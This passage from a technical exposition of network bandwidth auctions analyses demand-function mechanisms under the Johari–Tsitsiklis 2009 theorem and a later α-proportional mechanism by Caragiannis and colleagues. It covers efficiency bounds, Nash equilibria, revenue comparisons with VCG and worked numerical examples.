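Bidder $i$ receives $x_i=D(p,\theta_i)$ and pays $p\,x_i$. The number $\theta_i$ selects a curve, and in general it is not the payment. Suppose three bidders name 2, 1 and 1 on a link of 100 megabits per second. With the curves $\theta/\sqrt p$, the market clears when $4/\sqrt p=100$, so the price is 0.16 cents instead of the 4 cents it would be under the Kelly rule. The bidders still get 50, 25 and 25, but the first one pays 8 cents instead of 2 dollars. (Bidders who knew the rule would of course name different numbers.)

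The family restricts only what bidders can submit. Their true valuations can still be any nonnegative, concave, increasing functions that are smooth enough.

### Three conditions on the family

There must be exactly one clearing price for every capacity, any number of bidders from two upwards, and any numbers they name, unless all of those numbers are zero. Otherwise the rules wouldn't define an outcome. This requirement excludes the family $D(p,\theta)=\theta$, where bidders name quantities, because changing the price can't then bring the total to $C$. It also excludes $\theta e^{-p}$, because bidders who name small numbers would leave capacity unsold even at a price of zero.

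Johari and Tsitsiklis also require $D$ to be differentiable. Otherwise, limiting each bidder to one number would hardly be a restriction, since a bidder could encode a list of numbers in a single one, for example by interleaving their digits.

Next, each bidder's payoff must be concave in the number they submit, for any numbers the others submit and any admissible valuation. The paper imposes this condition so that the first-order conditions identify the Nash equilibria, as in the Kelly mechanism. It adds that proofs that an equilibrium exists usually need some assumption of this type.

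The remaining condition, expressiveness, requires that for any price $p$ and any amount $x\ge0$ there is some $\theta$ with $D(p,\theta)=x$, so that bidders can ask for exactly the amount they want. The family $(1+\theta)/p$ fails this condition because it is the Kelly mechanism with a minimum bid of 1 dollar, so a user who wants nothing at price $p$ cannot request zero.

If every bidder submits zero, there may be no clearing price, and the 2009 paper sets all payoffs to minus infinity in that case. Giving each bidder $v_i(0)$ instead, as in the earlier sections, doesn't change the result.

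### Why the shares must be proportional

Nothing in the conditions mentions proportional sharing. It follows from them, in an argument that starts with bidders whose valuations are linear.

A bidder with valuation $\alpha x$ has the payoff $\alpha x_i-p\,x_i$, where the amount $x_i$ and the price $p$ both depend on $\theta_i$. This payoff must be concave in $\theta_i$ for every positive $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is very large, the term $\alpha x_i$ dominates, so the amount must be concave in $\theta_i$. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, only the payment $p\,x_i$ is left, so the payment must be convex in $\theta_i$.

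Now suppose many bidders all name the same number and the capacity is large enough that the price is some chosen $p$. The more bidders there are, the less the price moves when one of them names a different number, and in the limit each bidder faces a fixed price. Limits preserve concavity and convexity, so at a fixed price the amount $D(p,\theta)$ is concave in $\theta$ and the payment $p\,D(p,\theta)$ is convex in $\theta$. Since the payment is a constant times the amount, $D(p,\theta)$ is also convex in $\theta$, and is therefore a straight line in $\theta$.

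In his thesis, Johari first assumed that payoffs are concave for price takers. He called this the least desirable of his conditions, because one would expect it to follow from concavity for price-anticipating bidders when there are many of them. He proved that it does follow, using the limit argument, in the same chapter.

By expressiveness, the line must reach zero and every positive amount as $\theta$ runs upwards from zero, and demand can't be negative. It therefore starts at the origin and slopes upwards. Writing its slope as $1/B(p)$ gives

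$$D(p,\theta)=\frac{\theta}{B(p)}.$$

At the clearing price, the amounts $\theta_i/B(p)$ add up to $C$, so $B(p)=\sum_j\theta_j/C$ and

$$x_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j\theta_j}\,C.$$

Every mechanism that meets the conditions therefore shares the resource in proportion to the numbers, as the Kelly mechanism does. The mechanisms differ only in how they set the price from these numbers, and as in the Kelly mechanism, the price depends only on their sum.

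The remaining step is to determine which functions $B$ are possible. Let $m=\sum_j\theta_j/C$, and let $\Phi$ be the inverse of $B$, so that the price is $p=\Phi(m)$. The inverse exists because each total has exactly one clearing price. If only bidder $i$ submits a positive number $\theta_i$, that bidder gets the whole resource and pays $C\,\Phi(\theta_i/C)$. This payment must be convex in $\theta_i$, so $\Phi$ is convex.

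The function $\Phi$ must also be increasing. If it were decreasing, demand curves would slope upwards, as with $D(p,\theta)=\theta p$. On a link of capacity 1 where the others' numbers add up to 1, a bidder who names $\theta$ would then pay $\theta/(1+\theta)^2$. By naming a very large number, the bidder could get nearly the whole link and pay almost nothing. This payment isn't convex, and Johari and Tsitsiklis show in the companion to their paper that the same problem arises for every decreasing $\Phi$.

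Since $\Phi$ is convex and increasing, $B$ is concave and increasing, and $B(p)$ tends to zero as $p$ does. Conversely, Johari checks that any such $B$ gives a mechanism that meets the conditions, as long as $B$ is twice differentiable and takes every positive value. The class is quite large and includes $B(p)=p$, which is the Kelly mechanism, as well as $\sqrt p$, $p+\sqrt p$ and $\log(1+p)$.

### Price takers still reach the optimum

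Changing the demand curves does not affect the amount that a price-taking bidder chooses at a given price. At price $p$, the bidder's best amount $x_i$ is where the marginal valuation equals $p$, and the bidder submits $\theta_i=B(p)\,x_i$ to request it. Expressiveness guarantees that such a bid exists. Because the amounts also add up to the capacity, every competitive equilibrium satisfies the conditions for maximum welfare.

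An equilibrium with price-taking bidders exists. If each bidder names $B(\lambda)\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is the bidder's welfare-maximising amount and $\lambda$ is the shadow price, the numbers add up to $B(\lambda)\,C$ and the market clears at $\lambda$. For the three users on the link of capacity 4, the optimal amounts are 2.5, 1.5 and 0 and the shadow price is 5. With the curves $\theta/\sqrt p$, they name about 5.59, 3.35 and 0. The total divided by 4 is $\sqrt5$, so the price is 5 and the payments are 12.5 and 7.5 dollars, as before. The mechanisms can differ only when bidders anticipate their effect on the price.

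### How much bidders hold back

Let $d_i=x_i/C$ be bidder $i$'s fraction of the resource. A price-anticipating bidder who names a slightly larger number gets more capacity, but the price also rises on everything they buy. At the best number the gain and the cost balance:

$$v_i'(x_i)(1-d_i)=\Phi(m)(1-d_i)+m\,\Phi'(m)\,d_i.$$

The left side is the value of the extra capacity. On the right are its cost at the current price and the extra cost of the capacity the bidder already had. Dividing by $1-d_i$ and writing $\psi(m)=m\,\Phi'(m)/\Phi(m)$ gives

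$$v_i'(x_i)=p\left(1+\psi(m)\,\frac{d_i}{1-d_i}\right)$$

for every bidder who receives something. For anyone who receives nothing, the marginal valuation at zero is at most $p$.

The quantity $\psi$ is the elasticity of $\Phi$, the percentage by which the price rises when the total of the numbers rises by 1%. For the Kelly mechanism, $\psi$ is always 1 and the formula becomes $p/(1-d_i)$. For $\theta/\sqrt p$, $\psi$ is 2, so a bidder with half the link stops buying when the value of another unit falls to three times the price, compared with twice the price under the Kelly mechanism.

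The difference comes from the rivals' demand curves. To get more capacity, a bidder has to push the price up until the rivals want less. In the Kelly mechanism, each rival spends a fixed sum, so a 1% price rise makes it give up about 1% of its capacity. Rivals with the curves $\theta/\sqrt p$ give up only half as much, so the price has to rise twice as far. When the rivals' submitted demand responds less to the price, taking capacity from them costs more, and a large bidder holds back more.

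Every mechanism in the class has exactly one Nash equilibrium. For each value of $m$, the condition above determines exactly how much each bidder wants. As $m$ rises from zero, each amount shrinks continuously from the whole link to nothing, so the amounts add up to $C$ at only one value of $m$.

### Why nothing in the class beats three quarters

A convex function that starts at zero is at least as steep at each point as the straight line from the origin to that point. So $\Phi'(m)\ge\Phi(m)/m$, and $\psi(m)$ is never below 1. $\psi$ equals 1 everywhere only if $\Phi$ is a straight line. The demand curves are then $\Delta\theta/p$ for some constant $\Delta$, which give the Kelly mechanism with bids in a different unit of money. Among the families that satisfy the conditions, the Kelly curves respond most strongly to the price.

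Suppose some other mechanism has $\psi>1$ at some value of $m$, and let $p=\Phi(m)$ be the price there. Take one large bidder whose valuation has slope $2p$ and very many small bidders whose valuations have slopes just above $p$. Each small bidder's share is so small that its marginal valuation almost equals the price, so $p$ can be the equilibrium price. The large bidder's condition is then $2=1+\psi d/(1-d)$, which gives $d=1/(1+\psi)$.

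The best allocation gives everything to the large bidder. Measured against that, the equilibrium achieves

$$d+\tfrac12(1-d)=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1+\psi)}.$$

This is 3/4 when $\psi=1$ and less than 3/4 for any larger $\psi$. So every mechanism in the class other than Kelly's has instances with an efficiency ratio below 3/4. By the 2004 theorem, the Kelly mechanism's ratio is never below 3/4, so it is the only mechanism in the class with the best possible guarantee.

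The theorem ranks mechanisms by their worst-case efficiency over all valuations and all numbers of bidders. A manager who knew a good deal about the bidders might prefer a different criterion. Johari and Tsitsiklis also note that the ranking carries over to networks. If users bid separately at every link, and each link uses a mechanism from the class, the guarantee is best when all the links use the Kelly rule.

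Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Basar had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 for a different class of mechanisms. They assumed proportional sharing and had a bidder who bids $w$ pay $c(w)$, where $c$ is convex. The Kelly mechanism, in which $c$ is linear, is the only mechanism in both classes, and it again has the smallest worst-case loss. As Johari and Tsitsiklis explain, a bidder's payment in Maheswaran and Basar's class depends only on their own bid, and unit prices generally differ between bidders. Demand-function mechanisms charge everyone the same unit price, but a bidder's payment generally depends on the others' bids too.

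### The exact worst ratio

For convenience, the last argument used a crowd whose slope was half the large bidder's, but when $\psi>1$ another slope gives a greater efficiency loss. Johari works out the worst case for every mechanism in the class. As with the Kelly mechanism, it is enough to consider linear valuations, and the loss is greatest when the large bidder faces very many very small rivals.

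Scale the valuations so that the large bidder's slope is 1, and let the crowd's slope be $y$, which is then also the price relative to that slope. The large bidder's condition gives $d=(1-y)/(1+(\psi-1)y)$, and the efficiency ratio is

$$d+(1-d)\,y=y+\frac{(1-y)^2}{1+(\psi-1)\,y}.$$

For a fixed $y$ this falls as $\psi$ rises, so the worst case uses the largest value that $\psi(m)$ takes anywhere. From here on, $\psi$ stands for that largest value. Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives $y=1/(1+\sqrt\psi)$. Johari and Tsitsiklis give a formula for the resulting minimum. Without a factor of $\sqrt\psi$ that cancels, it is

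$$G(\psi)=\frac{1-3\psi+2\psi^{3/2}}{(\psi-1)^2}\quad\text{for }\psi>1,\qquad G(1)=\frac34.$$

This simplifies further. Put $s=\sqrt\psi$. The numerator is $1-3s^2+2s^3$, which factors into $(s-1)^2(2s+1)$. The denominator is $(s^2-1)^2=(s-1)^2(s+1)^2$. Cancelling $(s-1)^2$ leaves

$$G(\psi)=\frac{1+2\sqrt\psi}{(1+\sqrt\psi)^2}=1-\left(\frac{\sqrt\psi}{1+\sqrt\psi}\right)^2.$$

The simplified formula needs no separate case for $\psi=1$, where it gives 3/4. The second form directly shows the fraction of welfare lost, which is 1/4 at $\psi=1$ and approaches 1 as $\psi$ grows.

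The family $D(p,\theta)=\theta\,p^{-1/\psi}$ has clearing price $(\sum_j\theta_j/C)^\psi$, so its elasticity is exactly $\psi$ at every price. At $\psi=4$ the formula gives $(1+4)/3^2=5/9$. In that worst case the crowd's slope is 1/3 and the large bidder gets a third of the link, so welfare is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59$. The Kelly mechanism with the same bidders would give the large bidder two thirds of the link, and welfare would be 7/9.

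| Demand curve | $\psi$ | Worst ratio $G(\psi)$ | Ratio for two users with slopes 1 and 1/2 | Price for those two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta/p$ (Kelly) | 1 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| $\theta/p^{1/2}$ | 2 | 0.657 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| $\theta/p^{1/4}$ | 4 | 0.556 | 0.804 | 0.139 |

For the two users, the curves with larger $\psi$ reduce the manager's revenue much more than they reduce welfare. With any two bidders, the ratio stays above 3/4 however large $\psi$ is. If their slopes are 1 and $\beta$, the ratio tends to $1-\sqrt\beta+\beta$ as $\psi$ grows without limit, and this is never less than 3/4. Very large losses occur only when many small bidders take most of the link while the bidder who values it most holds back its bid.

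The elasticity can also vary with the price, and then the worst price determines the guarantee. One example is $D(p,\theta)=\theta/\log(1+p)$. At low prices $\log(1+p)$ is almost equal to $p$, so the mechanism behaves like Kelly's. At high prices the submitted demand hardly responds to the price, and $\psi(m)$ grows without bound, so the guarantee over all valuations is zero. But if the equilibrium price is at most 1, the elasticity there is at most about 1.39, and the ratio is at least 0.707. A manager who used this rule would have to know roughly how high prices could go. The Kelly rule has the same elasticity at every price, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the price range.

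The test that a manager can apply to the shares extends to the whole class as well. If the largest bidder has a fraction $d$ of the resource, the efficiency ratio is at least

$$d+\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+(\psi-1)\,d}.$$

If no bidder receives more than a tenth of the resource, the Kelly mechanism guarantees 91% of the maximum welfare, but the curves $\theta/p^{1/4}$ guarantee only 72%.

### Limiting what bidders can say

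With a single price, letting bidders submit any demand curve can make the outcome far worse than restricting each to one number. This can happen even though one number summarizes a valuation only crudely, while a free choice of curve lets each bidder submit their true demand.

Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1. User 1 values capacity at 1 per unit and user 2 values it at 0.1. They may submit any demand curves they like, and they choose

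$$D_1(p)=1-18.1\,p, \qquad D_2(p)=0.91-0.1\,p,$$

with $D_1$ equal to zero once the formula turns negative. The market clears at a price of 0.05. User 1 gets 0.095 of the link and user 2 gets 0.905, so welfare is only about 0.19, when it could be 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium. User 2's curve is almost vertical, so user 2 insists on about nine tenths of the link at practically any price. If user 1 moves the price to $p$, user 1 gets $0.09+0.1p$ of the link, for a payoff of $(1-p)(0.09+0.1p)$, which is largest at $p=0.05$. If user 2 moves the price to $p$, up to about 0.055, user 2 gets $18.1p$ of the link, for a payoff of $(0.1-p)\cdot18.1p$, which is also largest at $p=0.05$. Above about 0.055, user 2 already has the whole link and would only pay more for it.

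User 2's curve overstates what user 2 is willing to pay. At a price of 0.5, user 2 would lose a lot of money on 86% of the link, but the market never reaches that price, so user 2 never takes the loss. Shrinking both user 2's slope and user 1's share can bring the efficiency ratio arbitrarily close to zero. Under the Kelly rule, these two users would get 10/11 and 1/11 of the link, for a ratio of about 0.92. User 2 couldn't submit a vertical curve under that rule, because the amount demanded on every Kelly curve halves when the price doubles.

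Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that essentially any feasible price and allocation can be an equilibrium when bidders submit arbitrary demand functions. They take the argument from *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Klemperer and Meyer, 1989), in which competing sellers each choose a whole supply curve and, without uncertainty, the game has an "enormous multiplicity of equilibria". The example with two users also depends on certainty about the capacity. If the capacity varied from day to day, the market would sometimes clear at other prices, and the rest of the curve would then affect what user 2 receives and pays.

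Their lesson is that when the manager can set only one price, restricting the bids may improve the efficiency guarantee. In an earlier survey, Johari and Tsitsiklis say that this reduces bidders' opportunities to game the system, which they count as an advantage of simple bids along with low communication. This advantage depends on the single price, because if the manager can charge bidders different unit prices, a fully efficient equilibrium is possible whether bidders submit one number or a whole valuation.

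However, limiting bids isn't enough. The allowed curves must also respond strongly to the price. With the curves $\theta/p^{1/4}$, each bidder still chooses a single number, but the guarantee is only 5/9.

### The premise of concave payoffs

Two of the three conditions are natural, since a market needs a clearing price and letting bidders ask for the amount they want seems reasonable. The requirement that payoffs be concave is more of a technical convenience, but most of the theorem depends on it. It forces the demand curves to be linear in $\theta$ and the price function $\Phi$ to be convex, and the convexity of $\Phi$ keeps $\psi$ from falling below 1. Johari acknowledges that he uses the condition to constrain the structure of the mechanisms as well as to characterise their equilibria.

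Whether payoffs are concave in $\theta$ depends on how $\theta$ labels the demand curves. Suppose the Kelly mechanism asked each bidder for the square root of their payment, so that $D(p,\theta)=\theta^2/p$. Bidders would have the same curves to choose from, and the equilibrium would give them the same shares at the same price. But payoffs would no longer be concave in $\theta$, so this version falls outside the class. It still attains 3/4, so the claim that only the Kelly mechanism does so applies only within the class.

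An equilibrium doesn't require concave payoffs. The curves $\theta/p^2$, which have $\psi=1/2$, respond to the price more strongly than Kelly's. Under these curves, a bidder who places almost no value on the link has a payoff that falls more and more slowly as $\theta$ rises. This payoff isn't concave, so a condition that requires concave payoffs excludes the whole family, even though the bidder's best choice is simply $\theta=0$. For any other bidder with at least one active rival, a larger $\theta$ lowers the bidder's marginal valuation and raises both the price and the bidder's share. The gain from raising $\theta$ can therefore change from positive to negative only once, so each payoff has a single peak, which the first-order condition still identifies.

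If payoffs have several peaks, there may be no pure-strategy equilibrium. Johari suggests studying equilibria in which bidders randomize and comparing expected welfare with the maximum, though he regards this as a significant departure from his approach. Curves like $\theta/p^2$ do not require this step. Caragiannis and colleagues do not assume that payoffs are concave, and the worst ratio of their mechanisms follows the same formula, $(1+2\sqrt\psi)/(1+\sqrt\psi)^2$, with $\psi$ below 1.

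## Single-price mechanisms that do better than the Kelly rule

The 2009 theorem does not cover demand curves that respond to the price more strongly than Kelly's, and some mechanisms with such curves lose far less than a quarter of the welfare. In 2026, Caragiannis and colleagues developed a family of these mechanisms. Each bidder still submits one number and everyone pays the same unit price, but the manager can bring the guaranteed welfare as close to the maximum as desired.

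### Shares and price from proxy valuations

The manager can't see the true valuations and so puts a simple formula in their place. Bidder $i$ names a number $\theta_i\ge0$, and the manager acts as if that bidder's valuation were

$$\theta_i\,\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is a setting announced in advance. This stand-in is the bidder's proxy valuation. The manager finds the division of the link that maximises the sum of the proxy valuations and charges everyone the shadow price per unit. (The capacity is 1 from here on, except where stated.)

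The slope of the proxy valuation is $\theta_i x^{-\alpha}$. It is infinite at zero, so every positive bid wins something, and at the maximum all the slopes equal the shadow price $p$. This gives $x_i=(\theta_i/p)^{1/\alpha}$, and since the shares must add up to 1,

$$p=\Big(\sum_j\theta_j^{1/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha},\qquad x_i=\frac{\theta_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j\theta_j^{1/\alpha}}.$$

The mechanism is called α-proportional because the shares are proportional to a power of the bids. At $\alpha=1$ the proxy formula divides by zero, but the slope is $\theta_i/x$, the derivative of $\theta_i\log x$. Kelly's network maximises this function, so the rule is the Kelly mechanism.

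Here is what happens to bids of 2, 1 and 1:

| $\alpha$ | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 50%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 |
| 1/2 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 2.45 |
| 1/4 | 89%, 6%, 6% | 2.06 |
| 1/100 | almost 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 |

As $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, the rule approaches a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder takes everything and pays their bid. The meaning of a bid also changes with $\alpha$, because bidder $i$ pays $p\,x_i = \theta_i x_i^{1-\alpha}$. Under the Kelly rule ($\alpha = 1$) this equals $\theta_i$, so the bid is a total payment. For $\alpha$ near zero it is almost $\theta_i x_i$, so the bid is more like a price per unit.

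### How much bidders hold back

It helps to write $s_i=\theta_i^{1/\alpha}$ and $S=\sum_j s_j$. Then $x_i=s_i/S$ and $p=S^\alpha$, and naming $\theta_i$ amounts to submitting the demand curve $s_i\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. Bidder $i$'s payoff is $v_i(s_i/S)-s_iS^{\alpha-1}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$v_i'(x_i)=p\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\right)$$

for anyone who receives something. This is the Nash condition from the previous section with $\psi=\alpha$. At $\alpha=1/4$, a bidder with half the link carries on buying until another unit is worth only 1.25 times the price, compared with twice the price under the Kelly rule. The rivals' submitted curves give up about 4% of their capacity for each 1% rise in the price, so taking capacity from them hardly moves the price.

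Take the users with valuations $x$ and $x/2$ again, and let $\alpha=1/4$. If $r$ is the ratio of user 1's share to user 2's, the two conditions combine into

$$1+\frac r4=2\left(1+\frac1{4r}\right),\quad\text{or}\quad r^2-4r-2=0.$$

So $r=2+\sqrt6$, and user 1's share is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$.

| | Kelly | $\alpha=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.816 and 0.184 |
| Price, which is also the revenue | 0.333 | 0.473 |
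| Payoffs | 0.444 and 0.056 | 0.430 and 0.005 |
| Welfare | 0.833 | 0.908 |

The users bid about 0.45 and 0.31. Both are worse off than under the Kelly rule, and user 2 loses a much larger share of its payoff. The manager collects more than the two users lose together.

### The efficiency guarantee

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for nondecreasing concave valuations with $v_i(0)=0$, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least

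$$\frac{1+2\sqrt\alpha}{(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2}$$

of the maximum welfare. The proof starts like the one for the Kelly bound. Let $g_i$ be the slope of a straight line that touches $v_i$ at the equilibrium share $x_i$ and lies on or above it elsewhere. (At a kink, choose the line whose slope satisfies the Nash condition.) Putting straight lines through the origin with these slopes in place of the valuations can only lower the ratio of equilibrium welfare $E$ to maximum welfare $O$. If $g_m$ is the largest slope, this gives

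$$\frac EO\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_i g_ix_i}{g_m}.$$

By the Nash condition, everyone who holds capacity has a slope of at least $p$. Bidder $m$'s own condition gives $p/g_m=(1-x_m)/(1-(1-\alpha)x_m)$. Counting bidder $m$'s share at $g_m$ and everyone else's at $p$ leaves

$$\frac EO\;\ge\;x_m+\frac{(1-x_m)^2}{1-(1-\alpha)x_m}.$$

The rest is a search for the worst $x_m$. One minus the right-hand side is a bound on the fraction of welfare lost, and a little algebra turns its reciprocal into

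$$\frac1{\alpha x_m}+\frac1{1-x_m}.$$

This is smallest at $x_m=1/(1+\sqrt\alpha)$, where it equals $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2/\alpha$. The loss is therefore at most $\alpha/(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$, which is the stated bound.

No better constant is possible. The worst case is again one large bidder with slope 1 and many small ones, whose slopes are now just above $1/(1+\sqrt\alpha)$. In the limit, the large bidder's share is also $1/(1+\sqrt\alpha)$.

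| $\alpha$ | Worst efficiency ratio | Price of anarchy | Large bidder's share, and the crowd's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 3/4 = 0.750 | 1.333 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | 1.125 | 0.667 |
| 1/100 | 120/121 ≈ 0.992 | 1.008 | 0.909 |

The worst loss is always less than $\alpha$ itself. A manager who wants to guarantee 95% of the maximum can set $\alpha$ to 0.08.

### Why the 2009 theorem does not rule this out

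Johari and Tsitsiklis concluded that the Kelly mechanism is the most efficient mechanism with one-number bids and a single price, and that even it loses some welfare. The α-proportional mechanism also has one-number bids and a single price. The 2026 paper cites the 2009 paper for a different mechanism, with individual prices, and doesn't discuss the optimality theorem. But comparing the two papers shows why both results can be true.

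In terms of $s$, the new demand curves are $s\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. Johari and Tsitsiklis use the same formula to illustrate their class, but with $\alpha$ at least 1. Two of their conditions hold for smaller $\alpha$ as well: there is exactly one clearing price, and bidders can ask for any amount they like at any price. The condition that fails is the one about concave payoffs. If the rivals' numbers add up to $T$, bidder $i$ pays

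$$\frac{s_i}{(s_i+T)^{1-\alpha}},$$

and the second derivative of this payment is

$$-(1-\alpha)\,(s_i+T)^{\alpha-3}\,(\alpha s_i+2T).$$

The payment is convex in $s_i$ when $\alpha$ is above 1, linear when $\alpha$ is 1, and concave when $\alpha$ is below 1. Since the payoff subtracts the payment, a bidder who values the link very little has a convex payoff when $\alpha$ is below 1. The 2009 proof uses convex payments to show that $\psi$ is at least 1, so that step fails when $\alpha$ is below 1.

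The same curves cannot meet the condition under any other labelling, such as by $\theta$ instead of $s$. Relabelling does not change the equilibrium shares, so if the relabelled curves met the condition, the 2009 theorem would limit the ratio to at most 3/4, which these mechanisms exceed.

Since the new guarantee is the function $G$ from the previous section with $\psi=\alpha$, the two papers together give a single curve that falls from 8/9 at $\psi=1/4$ to 3/4 at $\psi=1$ and 5/9 at $\psi=4$. The Kelly mechanism, at $\psi=1$, is the best in the 2009 class because it lies at the edge of that class, and the guarantee keeps improving as $\psi$ falls below 1. The theorem is still correct, but the broader conclusion that mechanisms with a single price and one-number bids must lose a quarter of the welfare in the worst case depends on requiring concave payoffs.

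### Equilibrium without concave payoffs

Without concave payoffs, a game may have no pure equilibrium. This can happen when shares are proportional to powers of the bids and bidders pay their whole bid, as in a Tullock contest. Suppose two contestants value a prize at 1 and win with probabilities proportional to the fourth powers of their bids. The first-order conditions require each to bid 1 for an even chance of winning, but each would do better by bidding nothing. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when many contestants have exponents between 1 and 2, so no known algorithm answers the question efficiently in all cases.

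The α-proportional mechanism with $\alpha=1/4$ also uses fourth powers, but bidders pay for what they receive. If two bidders each value the link at 1 per unit, each gets half of it at a price of 0.8 per unit, pays 0.4, and has a payoff of 0.1.

Each payoff also has a single peak, as with the curves $\theta/p^2$ in the previous section. Its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is

$$\frac1{S^2}\Big[v_i'(x_i)\,T-S^\alpha\,(T+\alpha s_i)\Big].$$

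As $s_i$ rises, the first term in the bracket can't rise and the second strictly rises, so the sign can change only once.

If a bidder's rivals submit numbers that total $T$, a share of $x$ costs the bidder $T^\alpha x/(1-x)^\alpha$, which is convex in $x$ for every positive $\alpha$. The bidder's payoff is therefore concave in the share they buy, though not in the number they submit.

It remains to find bids that are best for everyone at once. Caragiannis and colleagues do this with modified valuations, as in the proof for the Kelly mechanism. The slope of the modified valuation is now

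$$v_i'(x)\,\frac{1-x}{1-(1-\alpha)x}.$$

The fraction falls from 1 at $x=0$ to 0 at $x=1$, so the modified valuations are concave, and some division of the link maximises their sum. At that division, the modified valuations of all bidders who receive a share have the same slope. If the price $p$ equals this slope and each bidder names $s_i=x_i\,p^{1/\alpha}$, every bidder's condition holds.

If the valuations are also strictly increasing and differentiable, there is only one equilibrium, for the same reason as under the Kelly rule. (The paper's statement of this last theorem leaves out the fraction, but the proof includes it.)

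### The jump at the first-price auction

The first-price auction at the end of the family can have a price of anarchy as high as $n/2$, even though the worst loss vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

Caragiannis and colleagues show this with $n$ identical bidders, each of whom values capacity at $n$ per unit up to a share of $1/n$ and has no use for more. Dividing the link equally gives welfare of $n$. If two bidders bid 1 and the rest bid 0, the two highest bidders split the link, each gets a value of 1, and welfare is 2.

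This is an equilibrium only if each winner pays the full bid of 1. Under the payment rule for every positive $\alpha$, winners pay the price times their share, so each pays 1/2. A third bidder could then also bid 1 and get a third of the link, which would be worth 1 to them and cost only 1/3.

A different example shows that the loss can also grow without limit under that payment rule as bidders are added. Let two bidders value capacity at 1 per unit and bid 1. Let the other $n-2$ bidders each need only a tiny share of the link, worth 1/3 to them, and bid 0. If one of these $n-2$ bidders bid 1 instead, they would pay 1/3 for a third of the link and gain nothing. If they bid more, they would have to buy the whole link. So nobody has a reason to change their bid. Welfare is 1, but giving the $n-2$ bidders their tiny shares first would raise it to nearly $(n+1)/3$.

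The auction fails because nobody can buy a small amount. If two rivals bid 1, somebody who needs a hundredth of the link has to take at least a third of it or go without. With $\alpha=1/100$ and the same rivals, a bid of about 0.96 buys 1% of the link at close to the going price. For any $\alpha$ above zero, however small, a bidder can buy any given amount by choosing the right bid.

For the users with slopes 1 and 1/2, the auction has no pure equilibrium, because user 1 wants to outbid user 2 by as little as possible and there is no smallest amount.

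### Revenue compared with VCG

With linear valuations, the VCG mechanism gives the whole link to the bidder with the highest slope, at a price equal to the second-highest slope. Call that slope $\beta$, and let $x_2$ be the share that its owner gets under the α-proportional mechanism. This share is at most half, because the bidder with the highest slope gets at least as much. If $x_2$ is positive, the Nash condition gives

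$$\beta=p\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\right)\le(1+\alpha)\,p,$$

and if it is zero, $\beta$ is at most $p$. So the revenue is at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of what VCG would raise. At $\alpha=1$ this is the guarantee of one half that Johari proved for the Kelly mechanism. In the example with slopes 1 and 1/2, VCG raises 0.5, the Kelly mechanism 0.333, and the α-proportional mechanism with $\alpha=1/4$ raises 0.473.

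Caragiannis and colleagues prove the same bound for two bidders with any concave valuations. For $n$ bidders with identical valuations, VCG revenue is at most $1+\alpha/(n-1)$ times the mechanism's revenue. For three or more bidders with different curved valuations, their bound depends on the equilibrium shares and can get worse as bidders are added, so it doesn't give a fixed percentage.

The α-proportional mechanism can also raise more revenue than VCG. On the link of capacity 4 with three users, VCG would collect 8.5 from user 1 and 5.5 from user 2, for a total of 14. The Kelly rule collects 11.2. The α-proportional mechanism with $\alpha=1/4$ collects about 15.8 and achieves 99.8% of the maximum welfare.

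### The cost of a small α

The guarantee improves as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but precision becomes a practical worry. At $\alpha=1/100$ the shares are proportional to the hundredth powers of the bids, so raising a bid by 1% multiplies its hundredth power by 2.7.

For the users with slopes 1 and 1/2, the equilibrium bids are then about 0.500 and 0.477, the shares are 99% and 1%, and welfare is 0.995. If user 2 bids 5% too much, the two split the link about equally and welfare drops to about 0.75. The mistake costs user 2 only about 0.002, so user 2 has little reason to notice it or fix it. Under the Kelly rule, user 2 would have to double their bid to draw level with user 1. The guarantee holds at equilibrium, and the smaller $\alpha$ is, the more exactly bidders have to hit the equilibrium to get it. (In the paper's own simulations of bidders who learn by trial, pairs of bidders with very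 different valuations ended up with lower welfare at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=0.25$.)

Concentration is another concern. User 2's payoff is 0.056 under the Kelly rule, 0.005 at $\alpha=1/4$ and about half a millionth at $\alpha=1/100$, so even a tiny participation cost could keep user 2 away. User 1 would then be the only bidder and could get the whole link for almost nothing. The revenue guarantee therefore depends on users continuing to bid when they gain very little.

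*Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* looks at the same problem for a buyer who hires suppliers. When one supplier wins all the work, the others leave, and the buyer faces monopoly prices and has no replacement if that supplier fails. One of the paper's proposals divides the work by a power of the bids, with the exponent kept low enough that several suppliers stay in business. Spreading the work this way costs up to 40% more than the minimum with fourth powers, suppliers paid at the rates they bid, and 16 suppliers of whom none is more than twice as costly as the cheapest.

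Unlike that procurement rule, the α-proportional mechanism is not vulnerable to participants who bid under several names, for any $\alpha$. Once the total of all bids is given, the share and the payment are both proportional to $s_i$, so several bids from one person buy the same share for the same payment as a single bid equal to their sum.

Caragiannis and colleagues leave open what the mechanism guarantees when bidders have limited budgets or when there are several capacity limits. In networks where users bid separately at each link, the single-link guarantee should probably hold at any equilibrium. The argument that extended the Kelly bound to such networks works because a user's cost at each link is convex in the amount they get there, which is also true here. Whether an equilibrium exists when some links have spare capacity is a separate question, as it was for the Kelly rule.

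## Mechanisms that charge bidders different unit prices

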